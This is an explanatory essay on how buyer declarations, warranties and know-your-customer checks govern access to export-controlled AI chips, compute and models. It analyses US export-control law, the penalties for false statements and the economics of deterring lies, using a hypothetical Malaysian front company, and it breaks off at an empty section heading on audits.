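# Buyer self-certification and warranties as a condition of access to frontier AI and computing power

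## What a buyer declares, and what the declaration is meant to replace

Under buyer self-certification, a seller of restricted goods or services grants access based on the buyer's signed statement of who it is, whether it is allowed to buy and what it will do with the purchase. Companies that sell AI chips, rent out computing power or give access to restricted AI models often rely on such statements, with penalties for false ones.

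Suppose a data-centre company in Malaysia orders fifty servers from an American manufacturer, and the servers contain AI chips that US law restricts Chinese companies from buying. Before shipment, a director of the Malaysian company signs the manufacturer's form, which declares that the company is the final user, that no Chinese company owns it and that the servers will stay in its building outside Kuala Lumpur. The manufacturer could rely on this declaration and ship the servers. It could also first look the company up in the Malaysian register, trace the shareholders and send someone to see the building, but these checks take time and money and may lose it the order.

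The director signed a buyer declaration, the general term for any signed or clicked statement by a buyer about its identity, eligibility or intended use.

### What is on the form

A single declaration can contain different kinds of legal statement. For example, "No company with headquarters in China owns us" is a representation, which is a statement of fact that is either true or false on the day the director signs.

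"The buyer warrants that the ownership details above are correct" is a warranty. It covers the same fact as the representation, but it is a contractual promise that the fact is true. If the details are wrong, the seller has a claim against the buyer, though the claim is worth only what the seller can recover from that buyer.

An undertaking is a promise about future conduct, so it is neither true nor false when the buyer signs it. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, includes one in the standard wording of *Part 748*, its regulations on licence applications. The buyer states that "we will not reexport, resell, or otherwise dispose of any items" to an unapproved country or to anyone likely to divert them, except as the regulations or BIS allow.

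The export trade has its own document, the end-user statement, which names the goods' final user, location and purpose. In the Malaysian order, its central clause might read, "We are the final user of the fifty servers and will run them at the address below." In practice, an end-user statement combines several kinds of declaration. In the version that BIS prescribes, the signer describes its business and its relationship with the seller, states what it will do with the goods, and certifies that all this is true to the best of its knowledge. It also promises not to divert the goods and acknowledges that a false statement can lead to a fine or prison. If the facts or the signer's intentions change, the signer must promptly send a new statement.

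The official who signs the statement for BIS must know the facts personally, have authority to bind the company and have the power to control what happens to the goods. That official may not delegate signing to someone whose position does not carry that authority. BIS routinely requires the statement only for certain major defence equipment, though it can ask for one in support of any licence application. For computers that need a licence to go to China, it generally requires a different document, which an official of China's Ministry of Commerce signs and seals, so a government vouches for the transaction as well as the buyer.

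The same BIS instructions allow a buyer to write its statement on company letterhead, but the printed name and address "will not constitute evidence" of the signer's identity, the destination or the use of the goods.

### Who the buyer is, whether it may buy, what it will do

Whatever its legal form, a declaration makes up to three claims. The identity claim is that the company signing is the one it says it is. The eligibility claim is that the company belongs to the class of permitted buyers, which may depend on nationality, ownership or profession. The conduct claim is, for example, that the company will not resell the servers or let a banned customer use them.

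US chip controls determine whether the Malaysian buyer is eligible. BIS has restricted exports of advanced AI chips, and servers that contain them, since October 2022. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on how powerful the chip is, where it is going and who ultimately owns the buyer. As the law firm WilmerHale explains in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rules restrict exports of certain advanced chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, another country in Country Group D:5, or Macau.

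The ultimate parent is the company at the top of a chain of ownership. If a holding company in Singapore owned the Malaysian firm, and a company in Shenzhen owned the holding company, the ultimate parent would be in Shenzhen, and the firm's Malaysian address would not change that. Country Group D:5 is the list of countries under a US arms embargo. According to BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, which contains the list, BIS draws it from the State Department's list of embargoed countries, which prevails if the two differ.

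Exports that require a licence can still be approved. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A buyer whose ownership raises no concerns may still need a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that advanced chips for Malaysia and four other countries have required one since November 2026, with an exception for qualifying US-headquartered buyers.

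Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are the checks a seller makes on a customer's identity, ownership and purpose before and during a business relationship. They come from banking, where US banks must identify their customers, find and verify the people who own or control them, scrutinize riskier customers more closely, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to the government. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed extending KYC to companies that rent out very large amounts of AI computing power. Under their scheme, a provider would collect proof of incorporation, a tax number, the names of directors, and the nationality and government ID number of each beneficial owner. The US definition they use counts a person as a beneficial owner if they exercise substantial control over a company or own or control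 at least a quarter of it. The provider would then check the customer's information against government registries.

KYC differs from a declaration because the seller checks the buyer's claims against independent evidence. A seller who collects every item on Egan and Heim's list without checking them still has only the buyer's word. Identity verification checks who the buyer is, and eligibility verification checks whether the buyer belongs to the permitted class.

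A seller can check a buyer's identity and ownership at the time of sale, because those facts already exist. Egan and Heim expected this information to be easy to obtain, since companies already hold it for their banks. That may be optimistic. They also report that shell companies had made it hard for the US Treasury's financial-crime agency to enforce the banking rules, and a chain of ownership through several secretive jurisdictions can prevent even a conscientious seller from finding out who owns the buyer.

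A promise about future conduct, by contrast, cannot be verified on the day of the sale, because the buyer has not yet done anything with the servers. The seller can only test whether the stated plan is plausible. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) suggests asking the data centre to affirm that it has the infrastructure to run the servers, and treats a customer that cannot show enough power, cooling or floor space as a warning sign. But adequate infrastructure shows only that the buyer could keep its promise. Evidence of whether it did will come months later, from a visit, a log of use or a tip-off, if it comes at all.

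Declarations of identity and eligibility can also become out of date. A Chinese group may acquire the Malaysian company a year after delivery. Country classifications can change too, as when BIS (2026) removed Cambodia from Country Group D:5 in February 2026, after the United States lifted its arms embargo on the country. BIS formally addresses such changes by treating the answers in a licence application as continuing representations, so the applicant must promptly report any material change. The parties to the sale must make these reports, so BIS is still relying on self-certification.

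### Four places where a buyer gets access

The Malaysian order is for chips. A buyer who wants the capability those chips provide can also rent computing power, use a finished model on somebody else's machines, or download the model. In each case the seller is a different company, and it is in a different position once it learns that the buyer lied.

The seller of chips is the chip designer, a server manufacturer or, often, a distributor or reseller further down the supply chain. After delivery, the seller can refuse service and further orders, but Egan and Heim write that exporters can neither take chips back nor control their end use once they have been exported.

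With rented computing, the seller is a cloud company or data-centre operator, and the chips never leave its building. The regulations call this infrastructure as a service; lawyers also call it remote access. The seller can cut the customer off at any moment, and it knows how much computing each customer uses because it bills by the hour. It is harder for the seller to establish what the customer uses the computing for. Egan and Heim note that training a model and running a finished one both take a great deal of computing power, and that some providers sell "confidential" services designed so that the provider cannot look inside. They suggest inferring the purpose from the type of cluster, the way its chips are networked and the hours used, which tend to vary with it. A provider that watches those signs can partly check a promise about use while the contract runs, which the seller of a server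 cannot do from a distance.

Renting also makes it less clear who the "final user" is. The Malaysian company is a buyer when it orders the servers and a seller when it rents them out. It could keep all fifty in its own racks, as promised, and still let a company in Beijing use every one of them over the internet. For a long time the export rules did little to prevent this. WilmerHale quotes earlier BIS advice that a company providing computing capacity was outside the regulations because it ships nothing to the user. The November 2026 rule departs from that position for large-scale access by Chinese companies. A declaration that covers only the hardware doesn't address remote use, and since 2025 BIS has recommended that a buyer in the rental business also attest that it is not giving anyone access to train AI models on behalf of companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau.

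A hosted model runs on the servers of its developer, or of a cloud company that sells access to it, and customers send it requests and receive answers. As with rented computing, the seller can close an account. It is usually better placed to see what the customer is doing, because the requests pass through its systems, but it cannot take back answers it has already sent. The account holder may also be passing along requests for somebody else, which is a smaller version of the Malaysian problem.

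Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has the file and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer. The developer grants access, sometimes through a website that hosts the download. It can legally end the licence later, but the file will still work and, unlike a server, it can be copied at almost no cost. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the November 2026 rule removed the specific US export control on the weights of advanced models. A developer who wants to restrict a download now has to rely largely on its own terms and checks.

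The same declaration matters more for some purchases than for others. If a cloud company discovers after three weeks that a customer lied, it can cut off access, though three weeks of computing may be enough to do harm. A buyer who lies to obtain chips or model weights keeps them, so the seller has to check the declaration before handing them over.

### In place of checks, or alongside them

A buyer's declaration can either replace identity and eligibility checks or supplement them. If it replaces them, the seller grants access on the buyer's signature and relies on the penalty for lying to keep out ineligible buyers. When the seller also runs the checks, the question is what the declaration adds.

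The strong form is attractive because it is cheap. The buyer already knows who owns it and what it intends, so asking it costs almost nothing. Verification can cost much more. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions in the United States spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022. That total covers far more than identity checks, and a scheme limited to the largest computing customers would cost a small fraction of it, but it gives some idea of how expensive verification can become.

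BIS's general advice to exporters, in *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, has long been close to the strong form. Unless something suspicious comes to its attention or a specific rule requires more, a seller may rely on what the customer tells it and has no duty to "go behind" it. The seller may not deliberately avoid learning bad news, and it must inquire if it sees a warning sign. Since 2025, BIS has recommended the weak form for AI chips. It advises sellers to obtain a certification from the end user, but also to look into a new customer's ownership and date of incorporation and to ask for its business licence. It also recommends visiting the data centre or, failing that, having independent auditors confirm what the data centre has attested.

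A declaration is useful even alongside full checks. It is the only thing a seller can get on the day of sale about the buyer's future conduct. It also commits the buyer to a named user and address, which a later inspector can compare with what is actually in the racks. BIS says a refusal to sign may be a warning sign.

The first problem with the strong form is identity. If the name on the declaration is false, or belongs to a company with no assets and no staff, the seller and the government may have nobody to punish. On this view, a seller would have to verify the buyer's identity before it could sensibly rely on anything else the buyer declares.

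Checks can also miss a front company, which buys in its own name for a hidden buyer. Such a company can give its real name, produce a genuine certificate of incorporation and have no Chinese shareholder. It would pass identity verification without lying, and quite possibly eligibility verification as well. It lies only about being the final user, and on the day of the sale a search of the company register is no better at exposing that lie than the signature on the declaration.

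## What the law attaches to a false declaration

Suppose the Malaysian director's declaration is false, and a company in Shenzhen owns the firm through a holding company in Singapore. The legal consequences depend on who received the declaration. If only the American manufacturer did, the lie is a matter of contract law and fraud. If a US official also received it, the lie may itself be a federal offence, even if the manufacturer lost nothing.

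### A lie told only to the seller

The false ownership warranty breaches the contract from the day the director signs it, and supply contracts commonly let the seller terminate for a serious breach. Termination releases the seller from its remaining obligations, such as shipping more servers or supplying spare parts. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* advises companies that supply or operate AI infrastructure to add audit rights, triggers for suspension as well as termination, and a duty on the customer to cooperate with end-use checks. If these terms are well drafted, the seller can hold back deliveries or inspect the racks on suspicion alone.

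Damages are of limited use to the seller. They are meant to put the seller where it would have been if the warranty had been true, and it has usually received the full price. It can therefore claim only the knock-on costs of the false warranty, such as lawyers' fees, an internal investigation and perhaps a fine from BIS. An indemnity is a promise by the buyer to pay a list of such costs, which saves the seller from arguing over whether each one was foreseeable. The contract can also fix a sum in advance, but US courts generally refuse to enforce one that is out of proportion to any likely loss. All of these remedies are based on the seller's own loss, and the seller has no claim for the harm to national security that chip controls exist to prevent.

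Fraud is harder to prove than breach of warranty. The seller must normally show that the buyer knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true, that the buyer meant the seller to act on it, and that the seller did so and suffered a loss. To prove fraud over a broken undertaking, the seller must show that the buyer did not mean to keep it when it signed. But a fraud claim can be brought against the people who took part, including the director, whereas the warranty binds only the company.

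Prosecutors can also bring fraud charges, as they did in Singapore in 2025 over statements to server suppliers. The US wire fraud statute covers schemes to obtain money or property through lies sent electronically, and carries up to 20 years in prison. A buyer that lied may be guilty even if it paid in full, because the US Supreme Court held in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that someone who uses a material lie to bring about a transaction can commit fraud without intending any economic loss.

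### A lie that reaches the government

The general US false-statements statute, 18 USC 1001, makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. The usual maximum sentence is five years. Prosecutors do not have to show that any official believed the statement or that anyone lost money. The statute usually does not cover a declaration that goes no further than the seller, but it can if the seller passes the declaration on to an agency, because US law also punishes a person who uses an innocent intermediary to commit an offence. Courts have sometimes applied the statute even to lies told to private companies about work that a federal agency supervised.

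For exports, section 764.2(g) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), in BIS's *Part 764*, forbids false or misleading statements to any US agency, whether made directly "or indirectly through any other person". The rule covers statements made in an investigation, in connection with export control documents or to carry out an export. It also forbids concealing a material fact.

The Malaysian director can therefore break the rule without writing to the US government. The order now generally needs a licence, and BIS requires the applicant to disclose the name and address of every party to the transaction. When the manufacturer copies the director's false answers into its application, it passes them on to BIS. Even without a licence application, an exporter normally has to file an electronic record of a shipment this valuable, naming the final recipient.

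A false declaration that stays in the seller's files is harder to charge under section 764.2(g), which, as worded, requires the statement to reach an official by some route. But the same regulations also prohibit causing a violation, buying or transferring goods with knowledge that a violation is about to occur, and entering any transaction with intent to evade the rules. BIS could bring all three charges against a buyer who tricks a manufacturer into exporting without a required licence, even if the form never reached an official. BIS's *Manoj Bhayana, Respondent; Final Decision and Order* (2011) concerned a certificate with false and misleading information, and one of the two charges was causing, aiding or abetting a violation.

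Someone who rents computing power or uses a hosted model often deals only with the seller and submits no licence application or export filing. So a customer who makes a false declaration by ticking a box on a model developer's website will usually risk losing the account and perhaps facing a fraud claim, but not a false-statement charge.

Section 764.2(g) is stricter than fraud law about promises. It requires anyone who has made a statement, not just licence applicants, to report later changes, including changes of intention. If the Malaysian company honestly promised to keep the servers and a year later decided to sell them, failing to report the change would itself be a violation. Fraud law would require proof that the promise was dishonest from the start. The statute behind the rule, however, imposes the duty only on people who made their statement to the Commerce Department in relation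 to a licence, order or other authorization, so a buyer who signed only the manufacturer's form could argue that the duty never applied to it.

### The current maximum penalties

The U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties* makes a wilful violation punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Making a false statement is itself unlawful, so prosecutors who charge it do not have to prove that the servers reached China. A defendant convicted of breaching an export control also forfeits property used in the offence, the gross proceeds and the exported goods.

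Civil penalties do not require proof of wilfulness. The statute caps the penalty for each violation at $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Inflation adjustments have raised the $300,000 to $374,474, according to *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Vought (2026), in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, told agencies to keep using the 2025 amounts because a government shutdown had prevented publication of the price data needed for a new adjustment.

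For any sizable order, the maximum penalty is in effect twice the transaction value. In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (2026), his testimony to Congress as head of export enforcement at BIS, Peters described a $252 million settlement with the equipment maker Applied Materials as the statutory maximum, which implies unlawful exports of about $126 million. He also said that the financial penalties were too low to punish and deter. Two bills would raise the limit to $1.2 million or four times the transaction value. One is in the House, according to the Office of Congressman Keith Self's *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement* (2025). The other is in the Senate, and BillTrack50's *US S4883* (2026) lists it as in committee since June 2026.

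BIS can also issue a denial order, which bars a person from exporting goods covered by the US rules and can bar others from supplying those goods to that person. After certain convictions, including one under 18 USC 1001, the Commerce Department can take away export privileges for up to ten years and extend the ban to related companies. For a business that depends on American chips, such a ban could cost more than the fine.

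### What the form does for the seller

The declaration also protects the manufacturer, because several export offences depend on what the seller knew. The regulations define "knowledge" as awareness of a fact or of a high probability of it. BIS can infer knowledge if a seller disregarded or avoided the facts. In a policy statement on AI training, BIS (2025) said that exporters may not "self-blind" to avoid licence requirements. A sales manager who tells staff not to ask who owns a customer would be self-blinding.

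If the Malaysian form is complete and nothing else about the order looks odd, it is good evidence that the manufacturer did not know about the owner in Shenzhen. BIS's general advice lets a seller rely on a customer's statements until something suspicious turns up. The seller then has to resolve the suspicion before shipping, and a second signature from the same buyer may not be enough.

Some rules apply whatever the seller knew. BIS's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), makes its new control on data centres depend on "knowledge", but its summary of the existing licence requirement for companies with a Chinese parent includes no such condition. A manufacturer that believed a false ownership warranty could therefore have exported without a required licence, and the civil penalty provision has no exception for honest mistakes. The statute lets BIS consider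 the violator's culpability when setting the amount, so the buyer's form may reduce the manufacturer's penalty but would not undo the violation.

BIS's May 2025 guidance on AI chips puts the end-user certification fifth in a list of seven due-diligence actions for new customers. The seller should:

1. check when the customer was incorporated, and in particular whether that was after October 2022, when the chip controls began;
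2. examine its ownership for a parent in a restricted country;
3. assess whether its line of business fits the order;
4. notify it that the goods are subject to US export rules and where they would need a licence;
5. seek the certification, with details of every party and the intended use;
6. request a written attestation from the data centre that the end user may operate there and that the site can run the servers;
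7. assess the data centre's infrastructure, with extra scrutiny for sites of 10 megawatts or more.

Only the fifth and sixth actions consist of collecting a signed statement, and BIS recommends outside confirmation for the sixth. The fourth costs almost nothing and could matter in court, because a buyer who received the notice will find it hard to claim it did not know about the rules.

BIS suggests a certification in which the customer states whether it will use the chips itself, hold them as stock, resell them to a named company or rent out their computing power. The customer also gives the delivery and installation addresses and the locations of its own ultimate parent company and the end user's. It promises to comply with the export rules and to pass those requirements on to its own customers. The seller should check the answers for errors, such as a phone number from the wrong country.

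The guidance also lists eleven red flags. A seller can look up many of them without the buyer's help: a customer that bought no advanced chips before October 2022, a residential or virtual-office address, a website whose English and non-English versions differ, or premises shared with a company on a US restricted list. Three depend largely on what the buyer is willing to state: an undisclosed headquarters or ultimate parent, a data centre that does not affirm it has enough power and space, and a cloud company that does not affirm that its users are based outside China. A dishonest buyer can clear those three by giving false answers, so the form helps the seller least with the buyers most likely to lie.

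The guidance is advisory, so a seller does not break the law merely by skipping a step. But it describes what suspicious orders look like, which makes it harder for any seller to plead ignorance. Morrison Foerster writes that many of the AI chip smuggling schemes alleged in recent cases showed the listed red flags, and that this has raised the government's expectations of intermediaries. The firm adds that no single measure is enough in every case and that omitting any one is not fatal.

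Two recent settlements show that clean paperwork gives little protection to a seller that has other information, although neither case depended on a buyer's declaration. Mondaq's *BIS Settlement Highlights Russia Export Control Risks For EAR99 Items* describes a $1 million settlement by Container Manufacturing, an Ohio company accused of exporting about $265,000 of machine parts to Russia without licences. The company had periodically checked its customer against US restricted-party lists and apparently found no match. Then its bank refused payments linked to the customer, and the company asked whether one of the customer's partners could place the orders instead. In the other case, the software company Lambda Research paid $2 million over sales and services to customers that included Huawei's Japanese subsidiary. Some of its sales went through distributors, but the transaction documents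 identified the final customer, according to Legal 500's *BIS Enforcement Action Highlights Export Control Risks For Software Updates* (2026).

Under the November 2026 rule, a signature from an overseas data centre is not enough for an exporter to show it had no "knowledge" of restricted Chinese use, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The exporter should also obtain and keep records of the data centre's checks on its own customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the exporter must resolve that red flag before proceeding.

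The ban on acting with knowledge of a violation also applies to a seller that discovers the lie after delivery, and it covers servicing the goods. The manufacturer therefore cannot simply keep repairing servers it now knows a Chinese company owns. If a seller may have committed a violation itself, BIS treats voluntary disclosure as a mitigating factor, provided that the report arrives before the government has learned much the same information from another source and opened an inquiry.

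### A shell company in Kuala Lumpur

Some invented figures show what each remedy might recover. The fifty servers cost $300,000 each, and the Malaysian company paid the full $15 million in advance with money from Shenzhen. The company has $40,000 in the bank, no staff and one director. Six months after the first delivery, before a second order for fifty servers has shipped, an inspector finds the declared building empty. The manufacturer spends $2 million on lawyers and an investigation.

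| Remedy | On paper | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Termination | End of support and of the second order | Keeps back fifty servers, recovers none of the first fifty |
| Damages for breach of warranty | $2 million | At most the $40,000 in the bank |
| Indemnity | $2 million, plus any BIS penalty on the manufacturer (up to $30 million) | The same $40,000 |
| Fraud claim against the director | $2 million | Whatever the director owns, if a court can reach it |
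| BIS civil penalty on the buyer | Up to $30 million for one violation | The same $40,000 |
| Denial order | No lawful access to US goods | Little effect on a shell that has finished its work |
| Prosecution | Fine of up to $1 million per violation; up to 20 years in prison for the director | Nothing until the authorities arrest somebody |
| Forfeiture | The servers and the proceeds | Only what the authorities can find and seize |

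The warranty was clear and its breach is easy to prove, yet the manufacturer recovers at most 2 per cent of its costs from the company. It would recover more with a guarantee from a bank or from a parent company with assets, but not with a better-drafted warranty.

The director's location also makes enforcement harder. A US judgment has no automatic force in Malaysia, so the manufacturer would have to ask a Malaysian court to enforce it. An arbitration clause makes this easier, since most trading countries have agreed by treaty to enforce foreign awards, but an award against a company with no assets is worth very little. For a criminal case, the United States would need to extradite the director or wait for the director to travel abroad. Extradition usually requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries, so a fraud charge may be more likely to succeed than a charge of breaching US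 export rules. The people in Shenzhen would be even harder to bring to trial, because China has no extradition treaty with the United States.

Even with the director in court, prosecutors would have to prove intent. The director may be a nominee, paid to lend a name and never told who was behind the holding company. The wording BIS prescribes has the signer certify the facts to the best of its knowledge, so a director who didn't know the owner's identity might not have lied. The owner in Shenzhen knew the truth but signed nothing, and prosecutors would need messages or payments to connect the owner to the director.

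The buyer also benefits from delay. The limitation period for export violations is five years, which a bill described in *Mackenzie, Castro Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen Export Control Enforcement* (Office of Congressman Ryan Mackenzie, 2026) would double. The delay between delivery and discovery is more serious, because if the servers had spent six months training a model for a military laboratory, a fine would not undo the training. *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* (Mondaq) reports that BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in the 2025 fiscal year, only 54 of them before shipment.

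### The signature as evidence

A declaration can be worth having even if nobody recovers money under it, because it creates the record and the jurisdiction that a later prosecution needs. It gives investigators a dated, specific statement about ownership and a named person who made it, so they don't have to reconstruct what a salesperson and a customer said to each other. They can also obtain it without the buyer's cooperation, because the manufacturer is in the United States and the Commerce Department can inspect and obtain the records of anyone subject to the export rules.

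The point about evidence seems right to me only when the statement is specific. A named parent company and a street address can be shown to be false, but "we comply with all applicable laws" would prove very little.

 

The claim about jurisdiction is weaker. A buyer can agree in the form to the authority of American courts, which helps the manufacturer to sue, and a false statement made to bring about a US export gives prosecutors a basis for charges. But neither ensures that a defendant abroad will appear in court. For hardware, the signature also adds less than it might seem to, because the US rules apply to the chips abroad whether or not the buyer has signed anything. It could matter more for rented computing, where BIS's authority is less settled. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one.

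One of the more practical sanctions against a foreign buyer does not depend on a signed declaration. BIS can add a foreign company to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named on it, and BIS warned in its 2025 policy statement that it may do so even without a violation of the rules. Being listed can badly hurt an established data-centre operator, but the owner in Shenzhen can respond by registering another company.

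## When a penalty for lying would be enough

The shell company in Kuala Lumpur faced a fine of up to twice the value of its order, but it had only $40,000. A penalty deters a buyer only to the extent that the buyer expects to suffer it, and economists have a standard way to estimate this expected penalty.

### The deterrence condition

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated crime as an ordinary choice. A person commits an offence if it offers more expected utility than the same time and money would bring elsewhere. Becker wrote that expected utility as

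EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where p is the probability of conviction, Y is the income from the offence and f is the punishment converted into money. The offender keeps Y either way and pays f only if convicted.

The formula becomes simpler for a buyer who is neutral about risk, meaning that a 10 per cent chance of losing $100 is exactly as bad as losing $10 for certain. An ineligible buyer of this kind lies when

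g > p × f

where g is the gain from lying, compared with the best thing the buyer could do lawfully, such as ordering a less powerful chip. To deter the lie, the penalty must therefore exceed g divided by p. If a lie is worth $1 million and the authorities catch one liar in ten, the penalty has to be more than $10 million. If they catch one in a hundred, it has to be more than $100 million.

If the fine is twice the order's value, a buyer who gains 20 per cent of that value by lying is deterred if the chance of detection is above 10 per cent. A smuggler who can resell the servers for double the price gains the full value of the order, so the chance of detection would have to be above 50 per cent to deter them.

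Catching offenders is expensive, but a legislature can raise a fine at almost no cost. Becker showed that if offenders are neutral about risk or dislike it, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and punish those few very severely. He thought this might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined severe sentences with a low chance of capture. Self-certification without checks also relies on the severity of the penalty rather than the chance of being caught.

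Becker also gave reasons to doubt that policy. Judges and juries may refuse to convict if the punishment seems excessive. He cited research on seven serious crimes in the United States, including robbery and burglary, in which the probability of conviction usually affected the number of offences more than the severity of the punishment did. In his model, this means that the offenders liked risk, and a severe but unlikely penalty deters such people poorly. Chip smugglers may differ from burglars in this respect, but a director who agrees to front for a hidden buyer probably isn't unusually cautious.

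### A penalty the buyer cannot pay

Becker's formula takes it for granted that the offender can pay f. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, examined what happens when the offender cannot. Someone with $30,000 in assets who causes $100,000 of harm will treat the liability as if it were $30,000, since that is the most they can lose. Shavell's model concerns accidents, in which people choose how much care to take, but the same cap applies to a deliberate lie. If F is the penalty on paper and A is the value of the assets within reach, an ineligible buyer lies when

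g > p × (F or A, whichever is smaller)

Once F is larger than A, raising it further has no effect.

The example below uses invented figures to apply the condition to three ineligible buyers. The hobbyist wants a hosted model that its developer reserves for security professionals. The other two each want the $15 million order of servers, and the authorities discover each buyer's lie only after delivery.

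| | Hobbyist | Established firm | Front company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from the lie | $200 | $3 million | $3 million, to the hidden owner |
| Chance of detection | 2% | 20% | 20% |
| Penalty on paper | $10,000 | $30 million | $30 million |
| Loss if detected | $500 | $80 million | $40,000 |
| Expected loss | $10 | $16 million | $8,000 |
| Chance of detection needed to deter | Over 40% | Over 3.75% | None is high enough |
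| Result | Lies | Tells the truth | Lies |

The hobbyist probably has more than $500, but the developer will not pay lawyers to recover $10,000. It will close the account instead, which the hobbyist values at $500. The established firm stands to lose more than the fine, because its suppliers will stop dealing with it, and the table lists that loss as $50 million. The firm would tell the truth even if the authorities caught only one liar in twenty.

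The front company would lie even if it were certain to be caught, because it would lose $40,000 and gain $3 million. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan argue in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* for separating two problems that economists had treated as one, the wrongdoer who isn't caught and the wrongdoer who can't pay. More inspectors would help with the hobbyist, who has something to lose but is unlikely to be caught. They would not stop the front company unless they reached it before the servers were delivered.

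Shavell suggested criminal liability as one remedy, because people can fear prison even if they have no money. The front company's director can go to prison, but the owner is a different person. Suppose the director regards a prison sentence as equivalent to losing $1 million and thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of receiving one. A fee of a little over $50,000 would make the risk worthwhile for the director, and the owner can easily pay that out of a $3 million gain.

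Another remedy is to require buyers to have a minimum level of assets. A seller could do this by holding a deposit, which the buyer forfeits if its declaration proves false. With a 20 per cent chance of detection, the deposit would have to exceed $15 million to deter the front company, so any buyer, including an honest start-up, would have to find twice the price of the order. Shavell (2005) points out in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that such rules may keep out people with few assets who ought to be allowed to take part.

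Shavell's 1986 article also considers extending liability to parties with their own assets and some control over the wrongdoer, such as a parent company. A guarantee from the ultimate parent would do this by contract. A surety bond, under which a third company promises to pay the seller if the buyer lied, would give that company a reason to investigate the buyer. But that investigation would be a form of verification, which the declaration was supposed to make unnecessary.

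### Why a free statement carries little information

A seller might still hope to learn something from the form itself. Economists call a message "cheap talk" if it costs nothing to send and the recipient cannot verify it. Whether cheap talk is informative depends on what the sender wants the recipient to do.

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes a job applicant who knows whether her ability is high or low. If she wants the job that suits her ability, the employer can believe what she says about it. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, she will always claim that it is high, and the employer learns nothing. A buyer of restricted chips is usually in the second position. Eligible and ineligible buyers both want the chips, so both will certify that they are eligible.

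*Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) provides the general theory. In its model, an informed sender reports to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. The sender discloses only a range that contains the truth, and the report is more informative when the two sides want similar things. According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, the sender can reveal everything if their interests are the same, but if their interests are directly opposed, the receiver does no better than if the report were meaningless.

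Some buyers share the seller's interest in obeying the rules. A small cloud company may not know that having a parent company in Macau makes it ineligible, and would withdraw if it learned this from the seller's form. A declaration can screen out such honest mistakes even if there is no penalty for lying. Farrell and Rabin also think that some people tell the truth when they would gain by lying. But the applicants screened out in either of these ways are the least dangerous ones.

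A statement can separate the other applicants only if making it costs the ineligible more than the eligible. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, gives an example using education. One group of workers is worth 1 to an employer and the other is worth 2. Education makes neither group more productive, but an amount y of it costs the first group y and the second only y/2, because the more productive workers find it easier. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers get no education if 2 − y* is less than 1, and the more productive ones get y* if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold whenever y* is between 1 and 2, and the employer can then tell the groups apart. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer could not tell them apart.

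Signing takes every buyer the same few seconds, so only the penalty, which falls mainly on liars, can make a signature a signal in Spence's sense. The signature separates eligible from ineligible buyers only if the expected penalty for a false one exceeds what an ineligible buyer gains from access, which is the deterrence condition again. An eligible buyer must also gain more from access than it loses by signing honestly.

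A badly designed warranty can cost an honest firm more than a front company. Suppose the seller demands an absolute warranty about every shareholder, however remote, and an honest firm with large assets has a 1 per cent chance of being innocently wrong. If the chance of detection is 20 per cent and the penalty is $30 million, signing costs the honest firm an expected $60,000 and the front company $8,000. The warranty is then more likely to drive away the honest firm than the front company.

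Long forms have a similar weakness, since a professional smuggler may fill them in faster than a university department. Evidence of a working data centre is better, because a genuine operator needs the building and power supply anyway, while a shell company would have to acquire them just to support the lie. But this evidence doesn't rule out remote use by a hidden customer.

Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, connects cheap talk with costly signals by varying how much lying hurts the sender. The harm may come from random audits with penalties, the work of falsifying records or a dislike of lying. In his model, bigger lies hurt the sender more, and senders want the receiver to think their "type" is higher than it is. Almost all of them exaggerate. However much lying hurts them, some senders still bunch together at the highest claims, although the outcome approaches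 full honesty as the harm grows. If buyers behave like this, penalties will work better against a military laboratory that claims to be a bakery than against a company that slightly misdescribes its use to get into the least restricted category. Sellers should therefore expect many buyers to claim that category.

### Pairing declarations with audits

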